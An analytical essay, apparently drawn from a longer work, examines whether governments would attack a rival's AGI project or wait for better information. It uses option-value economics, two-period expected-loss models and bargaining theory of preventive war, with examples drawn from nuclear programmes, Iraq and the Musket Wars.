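# Uncertainty and delay in the decision to attack a rival's AI project

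## The choice between striking a rival's AI project and waiting

Analysts of international security have begun to ask whether a state would use force to stop a rival from building very powerful artificial intelligence (AI). They usually have in mind the United States and China, which compete in AI and both have nuclear weapons. Suppose the head of one government is warned that the other's leading AI project may, within some years, give its owner an advantage that nobody could undo. The warning may be wrong, and the project may produce little more than some profitable software. She can order an attack, which could start a war between nuclear powers, or she can wait and learn more while the project continues.

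A government that waits can still spy, negotiate or speed up its own research. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI sector more resilient and keep its leaders' long-term options open, whatever course the technology takes. A government may not even want the rival project to stop. Karl Mueller, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, writes that China might choose to be a "fast follower" that lets American firms do the pioneering and then puts the results to better use. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of separately written papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Espionage would suit that plan better than an attack, which would disrupt the work China hoped to use.

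### Terms

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Mueller's definition also requires that the AI can improve itself and create new applications on its own. These abilities lead enthusiasts to expect explosive growth and new military power soon after AGI arrives. A system could meet Burdette and Demelash's definition without changing the balance of power much. Superintelligence, a stronger notion than either, is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

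A rival has most to fear from a *decisive project*, meaning an AI project that would give its owner power its rivals could not resist or recover from. Mueller lists the capabilities that believers in AGI expect to have this effect:

- military and cyber weapons against which other states have no protection;
- defences that make the owner invulnerable, even to a large nuclear strike;
- economic growth fast enough to transform the distribution of power;
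- tools that can manipulate a rival's political system from outside.

These are hypotheses about what AGI would do, and no definition of AGI guarantees any of them.

A *preventive attack* uses force now to stop a threat expected to grow later, such as destroying a computing site because of what its owner might build there in three years. A *preemptive attack* answers a threat that the attacker believes is imminent, such as an assault the owner seems about to launch tomorrow. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be lawful, while merely preventive war usually is not. He uses "attack" broadly to include sabotage and cyberattack as well as open military strikes, and the consequences for the attacker depend heavily on which of these it chooses.

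*Risk* is uncertainty with known probabilities, as at a fair roulette wheel, while *ambiguity* is uncertainty with unknown or disputed probabilities. Our head of government would face risk if history showed that one AI project in ten becomes decisive. No such record exists, so the decision involves ambiguity. One adviser may put the odds at 2% and another at 60%, and neither can cite past cases to correct the other. Kreps, in her chapter of the collection, uses "ambiguity" more broadly, for anything unclear about a rival's capabilities, intentions or thresholds.

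### The argument for delay

The argument has four premises:

1. The costs of war are certain and immediate.
2. The power that AGI would bring to the rival is speculative.
3. Waiting brings information about whether the project is decisive.
4. The chance to act survives the wait.

The conclusion is that an unsure leader should wait, and that most leaders will.

Premises 1 and 2 do not get there by themselves, as a little arithmetic shows. Let $C$ be the cost of attacking and $L$ the loss if the rival completes a decisive project. Let $p$ be the chance that the project is decisive, and $q$ the chance that an attack would stop it. If the leader had to choose between attacking now and never attacking, an attack would have the lower expected loss whenever

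$$pqL > C.$$

Suppose that $L$, the loss if the rival's project is decisive, is a hundred times $C$, the loss from attacking, and that the attack has an even chance of working. Then any chance above 2% that the project is decisive justifies the attack. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the leader cares only about expected loss. A speculative danger can outweigh a certain loss if the danger is large enough, and here the survival of the state may be at stake.

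Premises 3 and 4 repair the argument by changing the leader's options to attacking now or deciding later. If she will later learn whether the project is decisive, and can still stop it then, she loses little by waiting and avoids a needless war. Economists call this gain the *option value of waiting*, meaning the benefit of postponing an irreversible act until more is known.

Kreps observes that AI progress is harder for outsiders to measure than missiles were to count, because it sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computers. She considers the period before AGI, when rivals' progress is unclear, more dangerous than AGI's arrival. States that cannot tell what a rival is building assume the worst, and striking early can become rational. If she is right, a leader who waits without learning anything only prolongs the danger. Kreps would shorten this period by having AI develop faster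 and more openly. But she assumes enough transparency for governments to track how well AI systems perform and how large their training runs are, which a secret military project would not provide.

Premise 4 depends on the *window*, the period in which an attack could still stop the project. Evidence that arrives after the window closes is useless for this decision, however good it is.

The conclusion also mixes advice ("should wait") with prediction ("will wait"), and the prediction depends on leaders actually reasoning this way. Mueller gives it some support, saying that leaders tend to be averse to knowingly taking large risks when they go to war. But he also says that bad decisions by clever, reasonably well-informed leaders typically contribute much to major wars. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, on geopolitical risks in a race to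 AGI, leaves open whether uncertainty about AGI would make the pressure for preventive action especially strong or discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and nearness of the danger remain unclear.

### The claim that states will not wait

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They hold that if a state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals will disable the project by covert interference or, at the extreme, open attack. They think such projects are relatively easy to sabotage, and they say the leading AI powers already face this threat. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off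 in which neither side can strike without being destroyed in return.

MAIM is meant to deter, so if it works, no state makes the bid and no state has to attack. But the threat restrains a racing state only if that state expects its rivals to act in time, despite the uncertainty that the argument for delay describes. If leaders facing that uncertainty reliably wait, the threat is not credible. MAIM therefore works only if premise 3 or premise 4 fails often enough, or if leaders will strike even when waiting would be wiser.

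One reason to think some states would strike rather than wait is what international-relations scholars call a *commitment problem*. A rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so a declining one may prefer to fight now. A government on the verge of superintelligence might sincerely promise to use it with restraint, but its rivals would have no way to hold it to the promise afterwards. The usual case for the United States racing to build superintelligence assumes that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if both assumptions are true, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, because the rival is also rational and wants to survive. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that strategic desperation drove into a disastrous war, and he finds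 it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel similarly.

Burdette and Demelash come closer to the argument for delay. After examining three scenarios for preventive war, they judge its probability low in absolute terms, but they find a state relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The more likely attacker would then be a state that already has AGI, contrary to the usual assumption. Such a state has seen what the technology can do, so its leaders may be much less uncertain about what a rival's version would bring. If so, the finding fits the idea that uncertainty restrains states from attacking, though a monopolist may also have more to lose and better means of attack.

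### Four unknowns

Uncertainty about a rival's project includes uncertainty about whether it would be decisive, how close it is to completion, and whether an attack could stop it. Knowing one of these doesn't settle the others. A project may be decisive but twenty years off, close to completion but harmless, or decisive and close but too widely dispersed for any attack to stop.

**The probability that the project is decisive** is $p$ in the sum above. James Fearon, a theorist of war who also writes in the collection, thinks it is very low when the target of the new power has its own nuclear weapons. He thinks AGI would not let its owner destroy a well-prepared nuclear force in one blow, because nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions and the defender can use decoys, randomise and keep systems off networks. He also thinks AGI would not provide a perfect defence, so its owner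 would have limited leverage over the United States or China, however rich it grew. He does not know whether AGI could let one side alone clear out hostile cyber intrusions while disabling the enemy's command and surveillance, which could greatly strengthen that side's conventional forces for a time.

If Fearon is right, a preventive attack would prevent little. A leader might still launch one, because leaders act on what they believe. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates whether American superintelligence would disempower China from whether China believes it would. It also mentions that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. A Chinese leader who shares that doubt may wait through a period that an American theorist would consider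 China's last chance to attack.

Forecasts of how near AGI is differ enormously. Within one collection, Brundage expects computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply by the end of 2027, while Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. The window for a strike also need not close when AGI arrives. Mueller assumes that economies and armed forces will take more than a few years to adopt AGI widely after it appears, and Fearon expects physics, engineering and production to delay the use of an AGI's ideas. Such lags would support premise 4, since a leader might see AGI arrive and still have time to act. They would help much less if the new system's first job were to protect itself and its owner. There may also be no visible sign that AGI is near. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst critical of MAIM, says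 there is no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack.

**Whether an attack would work.** The attack's chance of success, $q$, is easy to forget in an argument about how frightening the project is. If $L$ is still a hundred times $C$, lowering $q$ from one half to one tenth raises the required $p$ from 2% to 10%. $q$ also depends on what counts as success. An attack might only delay the project, and the value of the delay depends on what the attacker can do with the extra time. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI sector already make it hard to attack effectively. A more centralised Chinese effort might be easier to attack.

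Premise 1 is doubtful here because nobody knows in advance how much an attack on a rival's AI project would harm the attacker. A small act of sabotage might go unattributed and do the attacker almost no harm. An open strike on the territory of a nuclear power might bring a limited reprisal, a long conventional war, or a nuclear exchange. Mueller supposes that nuclear retaliation is very unlikely below some level of attack, but that neither side can be sure beforehand what that level is. He adds that small wars can turn into big ones.

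So $C$ is an expectation over very different outcomes. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that the attack costs a hundredth of $L$ and has an even chance of success, but that it also carries a 5% chance of a nuclear war as bad as the rival's victory. The expected cost rises from $0.01L$ to $0.06L$, and the project must now have at least a 12% chance of being decisive before an attack makes sense. The 5% is no better founded than any estimate of $p$. A leader who dislikes unknown odds therefore faces them whether she attacks or waits, and calling one option "certain" hides this.

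The correction does not favour attack in general. Uncertainty about escalation makes a large, open strike look worse, because the worst possible outcomes include national destruction. For small, deniable acts, premise 1 may fail in the other direction, because the attacker may expect to lose very little. Mueller points out that an attacker with little to lose has little incentive to refrain, even if the chance of success is minuscule. A leader could accept the argument for delaying a bombing but still approve sabotage, and then find that the rival does not consider the sabotage small.

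### Evidence for each premise

The closest evidence for premise 1 is the history of nuclear programmes, where leaders decided whether to attack before a weapon existed. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear technology has an observable infrastructure in a narrow niche, as Vaynman and Volpe stress, whereas civilian and military AI are deeply entangled and often functionally identical, so even the boundaries of "the project" may be disputed. Exercises in which experts play out an AI crisis can suggest routes to escalation, but the players do not face the consequences of a real war.

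Assessing Premise 2 requires two kinds of evidence. The first is about how much power AGI would bring, and it comes from forecasts, tests of AI systems and military analysis such as Fearon's. The second is about whether people give less weight to a danger because its odds are unknown. It comes from experiments on choice under ambiguity and from the records of past governments, which show whether leaders behaved like the subjects of those experiments.

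Assessing premise 3 requires knowing what outsiders can observe of AI development and how well intelligence agencies have judged secret programmes before. Analysts can use formal theory to value any information that arrives, but not to establish that there will be any. Premise 4 depends on the pace of AI development and on the rival's choices. Analysing those choices requires game theory, because a rival that expects an attack can use the waiting period to hide the project or move it out of reach.

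## How much waiting for information is worth

Economists worked out the option value of waiting by studying decisions with much lower stakes than war. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) consider a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve for recreation or open to logging. The authorities do not yet know how much the forest will be worth to later generations. They can preserve it now and still log it later if it turns out to be worth little, but they cannot restore it after logging if it turns out to be precious. Arrow and Fisher conclude that the authorities should subtract something from the expected benefits of logging to account for the options they would lose.

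Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells the example and quotes Fisher's later summary of when the argument applies. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, time must be likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one option must be irreversible. Any reversible option then has extra value. An attack on a rival's AI project has uncertain benefits and is irreversible, but it is less clear that time will reduce the uncertainty. Arrow and Fisher assumed that it would. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the information in the original model arrives with time, whatever the authorities decide about the forest.

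A firm has a similar problem when it could build a factory today or wait a year. Waiting costs it some output, but during the year it may learn that the factory would have been a mistake. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1983, shows that the firm should build now only if

$$\text{cost of delay} > \text{chance that news reveals a mistake} \times \text{size of the mistake}.$$

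This rule leaves out good news because a firm gains from waiting only when the news is bad. After good news, it builds the factory it would have built anyway. Bernanke notes that the result holds for investors who love risk as well as for those who avoid it.

He also points out that uncertainty is no reason to wait if it is unlikely to shrink soon. If the odds are poor, an adviser who tells the head of government "we don't know enough to attack" may have given her a reason never to attack. To give her a reason to postpone the decision, the adviser would also have to say that they will know more by some date and that what they learn could change her mind.

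Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), which Sunstein quotes, treats a firm's opportunity to invest as something like a call option, the right to buy a share at a set price before a certain date. Investing uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value among the costs. In a paper on antitrust, Pindyck calls this cost just as relevant as the direct cost of a machine or a factory. It can be large: in simulations in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986), for reasonable parameter values, an investor did best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost.

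### A two-period model

The leader's choice can take the same form. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. As before, $p$ is the chance that the rival's project is decisive, $L$ is the loss if a decisive project isn't stopped, and $C$ is the cost of an attack. The chance that an attack works is now $s$, because $q$ means something else later. The model adds $h$, the chance that a decisive project can no longer be stopped by the time the leader learns that it is decisive.

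In the first period the leader either attacks or waits. If she waits and learns in the second period that the project is harmless, she leaves it alone. If the project is decisive and the window is still open, she attacks, at the same cost and with the same chance of success as in the first period.

Attacking at once costs $C$ whatever the project is. She also suffers the loss $L$ if the project is decisive and the attack fails, so her expected loss is

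$$C + p(1-s)L.$$

If she waits, she loses nothing when the project is harmless. When it is decisive, she either loses $L$ because it has passed beyond reach, or pays for a late attack that may fail:

$$p\,[\,hL + (1-h)(C + (1-s)L)\,].$$

Both expressions contain $p(1-s)L$, the loss from a decisive project that an attack would have failed to stop in any case. Without it, the comparison is simpler. Waiting has the lower expected loss when

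$$p\,[\,hsL + (1-h)C\,] < C,$$

which rearranges to

$$ph(sL - C) < (1-p)C.$$

This is Bernanke's rule again. On the left is the cost of delay: the chance that a decisive project gets away, times what an attack in time would have saved on average. On the right is the chance that the attack would have been a mistake, times the cost of the mistake. Solving for $h$ gives

$$h < \frac{C(1-p)}{p(sL - C)}.$$

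The last step assumes that $sL$ is greater than $C$. Otherwise an attack would not be worth its cost even if the leader knew that the project was decisive.

Let $p = 0.3$, $L = 1{,}000$, $C = 100$ and $s = 0.6$. Attacking now has an expected loss of 220, against 300 for never attacking. Waiting is better than either if $h$, the chance that a decisive project gets out of reach before she learns what it is, is below 70/150, or about 0.47.

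If $L$ is instead 10,000 and the other values stay the same, the threshold falls to 70/1,770, or about 0.04. A one-in-twenty chance that a decisive project gets away is then enough to make waiting the worse choice.

| Expected loss | $L$ = 1,000 | $L$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 220 | 1,300 |
| Wait, $h$ = 0 | 150 | 1,230 |
| Wait, $h$ = 0.1 | 165 | 1,407 |
| Wait, $h$ = 0.5 | 225 | 2,115 |

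If a decisive project cannot get away ($h = 0$), waiting saves 70 in both columns. This is $C(1-p)$, the harm from a needless attack times the chance that the attack is needless, and it does not depend on $L$. But the harm from a missed chance grows with $L$ without limit, so very large stakes nearly erase the case for waiting. In this example, doubling $p$ to 0.6 lowers the threshold from 0.47 to 0.13, while multiplying $L$ by ten lowers it to 0.04. Persuading the leader that a rival's superintelligence would mean the end of the state may therefore strengthen the case for attack more than persuading her that the project will probably succeed.

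Higher stakes can have the opposite effect in economics. In Bernanke's main example, foreign energy exporters have formed a cartel and nobody knows whether it will last. Investors can build machines that save energy or machines that use a lot of it. Either would earn more than idle money, but for a time they build neither. If all the possible returns rise but also move further apart, investors may become even more reluctant to build, because choosing the wrong machine is now a bigger mistake. In the attack model, a larger $L$ does not change how bad a mistaken attack would be.

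Much now depends on $h$, which may be close to 1 if the evidence that settles the question arrives only when the window closes. An essay on Iran from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes this problem for nuclear programmes. A weapons test would remove all doubt, but a state cannot wait for one, because a failed attack might then bring nuclear retaliation. If it attacks shortly before the rival has enough material for a weapon, it needs conclusive intelligence. The problem could be worse with AI, because the only convincing proof that a project is decisive may be the advantage its owner gains from it, and waiting for that proof would mean never attacking.

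The political scientist Jack Levy expects the motive for preventive war to depend on similar quantities: how fast a state expects to decline militarily, how inferior it will become, how likely a later war is, and how likely it is to win a war now at acceptable cost. A faster decline would raise $h$. Greater inferiority and a likelier war would raise $L$, and the prospects of a war now correspond to $s$ and $C$. But Levy assumes that leaders perceive their state is declining, while the leader in this model does not know whether the rival's project will make hers decline, so she has something to learn.

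The model also treats $h$ as fixed, though a rival would raise $h$ by hiding its project or speeding it up. Gauthier writes in *The Risk of War* that economists have rarely included options of this kind in a game between opponents.

### Intelligence that misses decisive projects

So far the leader has learned the truth for certain whenever she learned it in time. Suppose instead that a decisive project still within reach sets off a warning with probability $q$, and that a harmless project never does. She attacks only if she gets a warning. She then gets to attack a decisive project in time with probability $(1-h)q$, so in the formula $h$ becomes

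$$1-(1-h)q.$$

With $L = 1{,}000$, $h = 0.1$ and $q = 0.6$, this is 0.46, just under the threshold of 0.47. Waiting has an expected loss of 219, against 220 for attacking at once. With perfect intelligence, the expected loss from waiting would be 165. So even though the window will very probably stay open, missing four in ten decisive projects removes almost all of the advantage of waiting.

Even a low rate of false alarms would erase this small advantage. If one harmless project in fifty also set off a warning, the needless attacks would add 1.4 to the expected loss from waiting, and attacking at once would be slightly better. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) describes the 2003 invasion of Iraq as apparently the result of a false alarm, since searches after the war found none of the weapons of mass destruction that the American and British governments had expected.

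The absence of a warning is also evidence. If the leader has had no warning and can still reach the project, the chance that it is decisive has fallen from 30% to about 13%. At $L = 1{,}000$, an attack is justified only if that chance is above one in six, so she is right to hold back. Governments don't always revise their estimates in this way. Stern and Wiener report that when United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002 and found no weapons of mass destruction, American intelligence agencies were not persuaded.

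At $L = 10{,}000$, an attack is worthwhile whenever the chance that the project is decisive exceeds 1.7%. The leader would now attack at 13%, so she would attack with or without a warning, and waiting for one would be pointless. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that when the only choice is between full development and none, Arrow and Fisher's option value cannot exceed the value of the information. The leader's choice is also all-or-nothing, and information that cannot change her decision is worth nothing to her. If a decisive project had only a 2% chance of getting away, $q$ would have to be above 98% for waiting to be better than attacking immediately at these stakes. Whether intelligence on an AI project could be nearly that good is an empirical question.

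### Later losses and short terms of office

The cost of an attack begins at once, while the loss from a rival's decisive project may be years away. People and governments usually discount later losses, which means that they give them less weight than present ones. To include this, let every period of delay multiply a cost by $\delta$, and let $L$ fall one period after a late attack would. The threshold becomes

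$$h < \frac{C(1-\delta p)}{\delta p(\delta sL - C)}.$$

With $L = 1{,}000$, a discount factor of $\delta = 0.9$ raises the threshold from 0.47 to 0.61. Discounting favours delay because it reduces the distant loss most, the cost of a late attack less, and the cost of an attack today not at all. It makes little difference when the stakes are very large: at $L = 10{,}000$ the threshold rises only from 0.04 to 0.05.

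Discounting has the opposite effect in Bernanke's model. His investors give up output now in order to choose better later, so patient investors wait and impatient ones build. A leader who postpones an attack keeps the peace now and accepts a danger later, so impatient leaders are the ones who wait.

A short term of office can have a stronger effect than ordinary discounting. Suppose the leader cares only about what happens while she is in office, and thinks the rival's power is equally likely to be felt during her term or after it. A loss of 1,000 to the state then counts as 500 for her. The expected benefit of an attack, $psL$, is 90, which is less than its cost of 100, so she won't attack whatever $h$ is. But the threshold for the state is still 0.47. If $h$ is above that, the prediction that she will wait is correct, but advising her to wait would be wrong because the state would be better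 off attacking.

Very large stakes also weaken this incentive to wait. If $L$ is 10,000 to the state and 5,000 to the leader, her threshold is 0.08, and she would wait only if a decisive project was very unlikely to move beyond the reach of an attack. The end of a term can also be a reason to hurry, because a leader who is sure that her successor would never attack may treat her last day in office as the last chance to do so.

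### When both choices are irreversible

The redwood example has a reversible option, since an uncut forest can be cut later. A leader deciding whether to attack may have no such option. She cannot undo a war, and if she waits and the rival completes a decisive project, she cannot undo that either. The arguments from irreversibility for waiting and for attacking would then seem to cancel out.

Sunstein finds the same difficulty in climate policy. Greenhouse gases can stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so the judge Richard Posner argues for early cuts, which he describes as buying an option to slow warming more cheaply later. But money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either, and some economists conclude that governments should wait. Policy costs can be as irreversible as the damage a policy prevents. The OECD gives the example of fishing boats, which their owners cannot readily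 convert to other uses. Sunstein concludes that "wait and learn" makes sense only if very little is lost by waiting, and that the choice depends on the likelihood and size of the losses on each side.

The two-period model makes this comparison, with $h$ and $L$ on one side and $C$ on the other. The objection refutes the argument that leaders should wait because war is irreversible, but it doesn't refute the formula.

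It also defeats the opposite argument, which appeals to precaution. The precautionary principle, used in environmental law, holds that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction against serious or irreversible harm. Stern and Wiener argue that the American national security strategy of 2002 applied this principle to terrorism and hostile states. President Bush said that waiting for threats to materialise fully would mean waiting too long. Kenneth Pollack, who made the case for invading Iraq, thought the choice was between a war that would do significant harm now and one that would do unimaginable harm later.

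Stern and Wiener accept part of this reasoning. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people amounts to 5,000 expected deaths a year, and a government should not ignore that just because the chance is small. But they consider it a mistake to ask only whether the threat is real. Their reasons fit the model, in which an uncertain threat can justify an attack, but even certainty about the threat does not justify one if $sL$ is smaller than $C$.

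They also argue that an attack creates dangers of its own. They say the invasion of Iraq may have helped terrorists recruit, scattered dangerous materials, encouraged other states to strike first, and made allies less likely to believe the next warning. Its cost was also hard to predict. Before the war, the economist William Nordhaus estimated it at between about \$100 billion and \$1.9 trillion over a decade. They warn that Pollack's argument would justify attacking countries that cannot currently do harm, based on guesses about their plans. Elsewhere, Sunstein observes that anyone who tries to guard against every risk will end up forbidding every possible step, "including no step at all".

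An attack on a nuclear power can lead to a loss as large as $L$. If, as in the earlier example, the attack carries a 5% chance of a nuclear war as bad as the rival's victory, $C$ becomes $100 + 0.05L$. This raises the threshold for $h$ from 0.47 to 0.78 at $L = 1{,}000$, and from 0.04 to 0.26 at $L = 10{,}000$. However large $L$ becomes, the threshold never falls below 0.21.

Very large stakes remove the case for waiting only if they are all on one side. Someone who would attack and someone who would wait may disagree mainly about how likely an attack is to end in a catastrophe of the same order. That likelihood matters even when it is small. If it is 1% instead of 5%, the threshold can fall as low as 0.04, and a modest chance that the project moves out of reach is again enough to justify attacking.

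### Measures that a government can undo

A government can take steps while it waits that change how much waiting is worth. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. The nearest equivalent here would be a measure that extends the time in which an attack could still work, such as an agreement with the rival to pause the most worrying work, or restrictions on the equipment it can buy.

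In the first set of numbers, with $L = 1{,}000$ and no added risk of nuclear war, waiting has an expected loss of 240 when $h$ is 0.6. Attacking has an expected loss of 220, so the leader should attack. If a measure that adds 10 to the expected loss of waiting reduced $h$ to 0.3, waiting would have an expected loss of 205, including that 10, and she should wait. A complete freeze, with $h$ at zero, would be worth up to 70 to a leader who would otherwise attack, because she can expect to reduce her loss by that much by avoiding a needless war.

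At $L = 10{,}000$ a complete freeze is still worth 70 to such a leader, but halving $h$ from 0.6 to 0.3 is worth nothing to her, because $h$ would still be far above the threshold of 0.04 and she would attack anyway. To change her decision, a measure costing 10 would have to bring $h$ below about 0.03.

Other measures reduce $L$. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would do this if it made a rival's success less harmful. In the example, halving $L$ from 1,000 to 500 removes the case for attack, as it did for the leader who discounted what happened after her term. Such a defensive measure also keeps much of its value if the rival's project turns out to be ordinary software.

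Trade restrictions are only partly reversible. If the project proves harmless, the government can lift them, so a mistaken restriction does less harm than it would if it were permanent. By Bernanke's rule, the government therefore has less reason to postpone restrictions than to postpone an attack. But firms do not recover the sales they have lost, and a rival that has meanwhile learned to make the restricted equipment itself keeps that ability.

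Waiting is less attractive when the attack is smaller and does less harm to the attacker, $C$. Only the ratio of $L$ to $C$ matters in the basic formula, so dividing $C$ by ten has the same effect as multiplying $L$ by ten. If an act of sabotage lowers $C$ from 100 to 10 and is just as likely to work, the threshold falls from 0.47 to 0.04. The option value of waiting therefore restrains a government much less from sabotage than from open war, provided that sabotage really does keep $C$ low. If it carries the same 5% chance of a nuclear war as bad as $L$, the expected value of $C$ is 60 and the threshold rises to 0.26.

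A government can also lower $h$ by preparing its decision in advance. Stern and Wiener answer the complaint that analysis causes fatal delay by arguing that officials can analyse hypothetical cases beforehand and update the analysis quickly when a real case arises. They add that officials should keep analysing only while the improvement in the decision is worth more than the time lost. A leader who has already settled what evidence would justify an attack can decide faster when it arrives, which gives a decisive project less time to escape attack.

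## How a rival's reactions change the value of waiting

The two-period model took $h$, the chance that a decisive project gets out of reach, as given. A real rival would estimate how long the leader is likely to wait and plan around that. But war can also occur when the rival hides nothing and does not act strategically.

### A promise the rival cannot keep

Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year for ten years. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the war costs each side 10 a year. The leader's state has an 80% chance of winning a war this year. That chance falls to 30% from next year, when the rival finishes its project.

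A war now would give the leader $80 - 10 = 70$ a year, or 700 over ten years, and the rival only 10 a year. Both would do better to stay at peace and split the benefits 80 to 20 every year. But from the second year the rival could get $70 - 10 = 60$ a year by fighting, so it would demand at least 60 and leave the leader 40 at most. Even if the rival gives up everything in the first year, the leader can expect no more than $100 + 9 \times 40 = 460$ from peace, so she does better to fight now.

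Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, quote Fearon's 1995 result that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear a later attack. A rival's assurance that it will never start a war therefore doesn't solve this commitment problem.

If war is costly enough, the leader can do better by keeping the peace. If war cost each side 25 a year, the rival could demand only 45 after its project succeeded, and the leader would get 595 from peace against 550 from war. War between nuclear powers could easily cost that much. But if the project were so decisive that it left the leader with nothing from the second year on, peace would be worth only 100 to her, and she should fight even at the higher cost.

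### A shift in power that may never come

In the earlier bargaining models of Fearon and Robert Powell, both sides know that the balance of power will shift. Bas and Coe make the shift uncertain. One state already has a new military technology and the other does not. In each round, one of them proposes a division of the benefits, and the other accepts, refuses or goes to war. If they stay at peace, the second state gets the technology before the next round with some probability. Both states know this probability and what the technology does.

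Let $\lambda$ be the chance per round that the second state gets it, and $D$ the resulting fall in the first state's chance of victory. Let $K$ be the two sides' combined cost of war per round, and $w$ what a war now would bring the first state per round, both as shares of the total benefits. With the discount factor $\delta$, the first state attacks if

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\lambda\,(D-K) > 1-w.$$

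The left side is the future loss that a war would avoid. The right side is what the state gives up today by fighting, given that the other side could offer it at most everything. In the example above, $D$ is 0.5, $K$ is 0.2 and $w$ is 0.7. With $\delta = 0.9$, the state attacks only if $\lambda$ is above 11%. If $K$ were larger than $D$, the state would not attack even if the shift were certain.

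So a speculative shift favours peace, which is a premise of the argument for delay. But a leader whose advisers expect the rival to have AGI before the end of the decade could easily put the chance above the threshold of 11% a year.

Bas and Coe apply the model to the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand. European ships brought muskets to the northern Māori tribes first, and these tribes expected trade to spread the guns to others very soon. They could see what a musket did and had good reason to think $\lambda$ was high, and they attacked while they still had the advantage. By some estimates the wars reduced the native population by more than a quarter.

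### Progress that the leader cannot see

Usually $\lambda$ rises as a project advances. Bas and Coe show that the rival's opponent may then put off its attack, because each year of delay also puts off the costs of war. Suppose the opponent's leader believes the rival has a 2% chance of success this year, then 4%, 7% and 12%. She waits three years and attacks at the start of the fourth, when the chance passes her threshold of 11%. By then the rival has had a 12.5% chance of finishing. If it has finished, Bas and Coe call it "lucky", and she has missed her opportunity even though waiting was the right choice. They suggest that something like this may help explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme before 1949.

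A leader who could watch every step of the work would wait until the day before completion and then attack, leaving the rival no chance of finishing. This gives the rival a strong reason to hide its progress. If it hides its progress successfully, her estimate of the completion date spreads out over many years. Suppose she settles on an 8% chance of completion each year. That stays below the 11% at which she would attack, so she never does, and the rival has a 57% chance of finishing within ten years. The rival doesn't need to persuade her that the project will fail, only to keep her from knowing which year it will finish.

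In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe model how a leader monitors a rival's nuclear programme. The rival gets the weapon by completing the second of two stages. In each round the leader attacks or makes an offer, the rival can invest, and chance decides whether the programme advances. The leader may then learn which stage it has reached. In the case they analyse, she attacks at once if she learns that the programme is in its second stage. She becomes more suspicious after each round without news, because the programme has had more time to reach that stage.

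Their formula for her suspicion gives very different results for different kinds of programme. In the table below, the first programme has a 20% chance a year of completing the first stage and then a 10% chance a year of completing the second. The other programme has a hard first stage, with a 5% chance a year, and a quick second stage, with a 50% chance a year.

| Years without news | Suspicion, slow last stage | Suspicion, quick last stage |
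|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 3% |
| 2 | 32% | 4% |
| 4 | 52% | 5% |
| 8 | 74% | 5% |

If the last stage is slow, a leader who attacks once her suspicion passes one half will do so after four silent years. There is then a 48% chance that the programme is still in its first stage and the attack is premature. The model therefore produces both delay and what Bas and Coe call "mistaken" wars.

If the last stage is quick, a leader deciding whether to attack never puts the chance that her rival has entered it above about 5%, because a programme that had entered it would probably have finished already. The chance that the programme finishes within the next year never exceeds 5% either. She may keep waiting because no single year seems dangerous enough to justify a war, and then lose when the rival finishes.

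### A decision to build that the leader cannot see

Both of these models assume the leader knows that the rival is trying. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) drops this assumption. The rival chooses whether to invest in new military power, and the leader gets only an imperfect signal of its choice before she decides whether to attack. If she could see the investment clearly, there would be peace, because the rival would expect an attack if it built and so would not build. Since she may miss the investment, the rival is tempted to build in secret and present her with the finished result. Knowing this, she may attack without conclusive evidence.

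In Debs and Monteiro's two-period game, the rival has no reason to build if its discounted gain in power is worth less than the investment costs, and the leader has no reason to attack if that gain is smaller than the cost of war. Suppose the gain is worth 0.45, the investment costs 0.1 and a war costs 0.2, so that neither condition holds. The rival is still deterred if the gain, multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, is below 0.1, which requires the leader to detect at least 78% of such projects.

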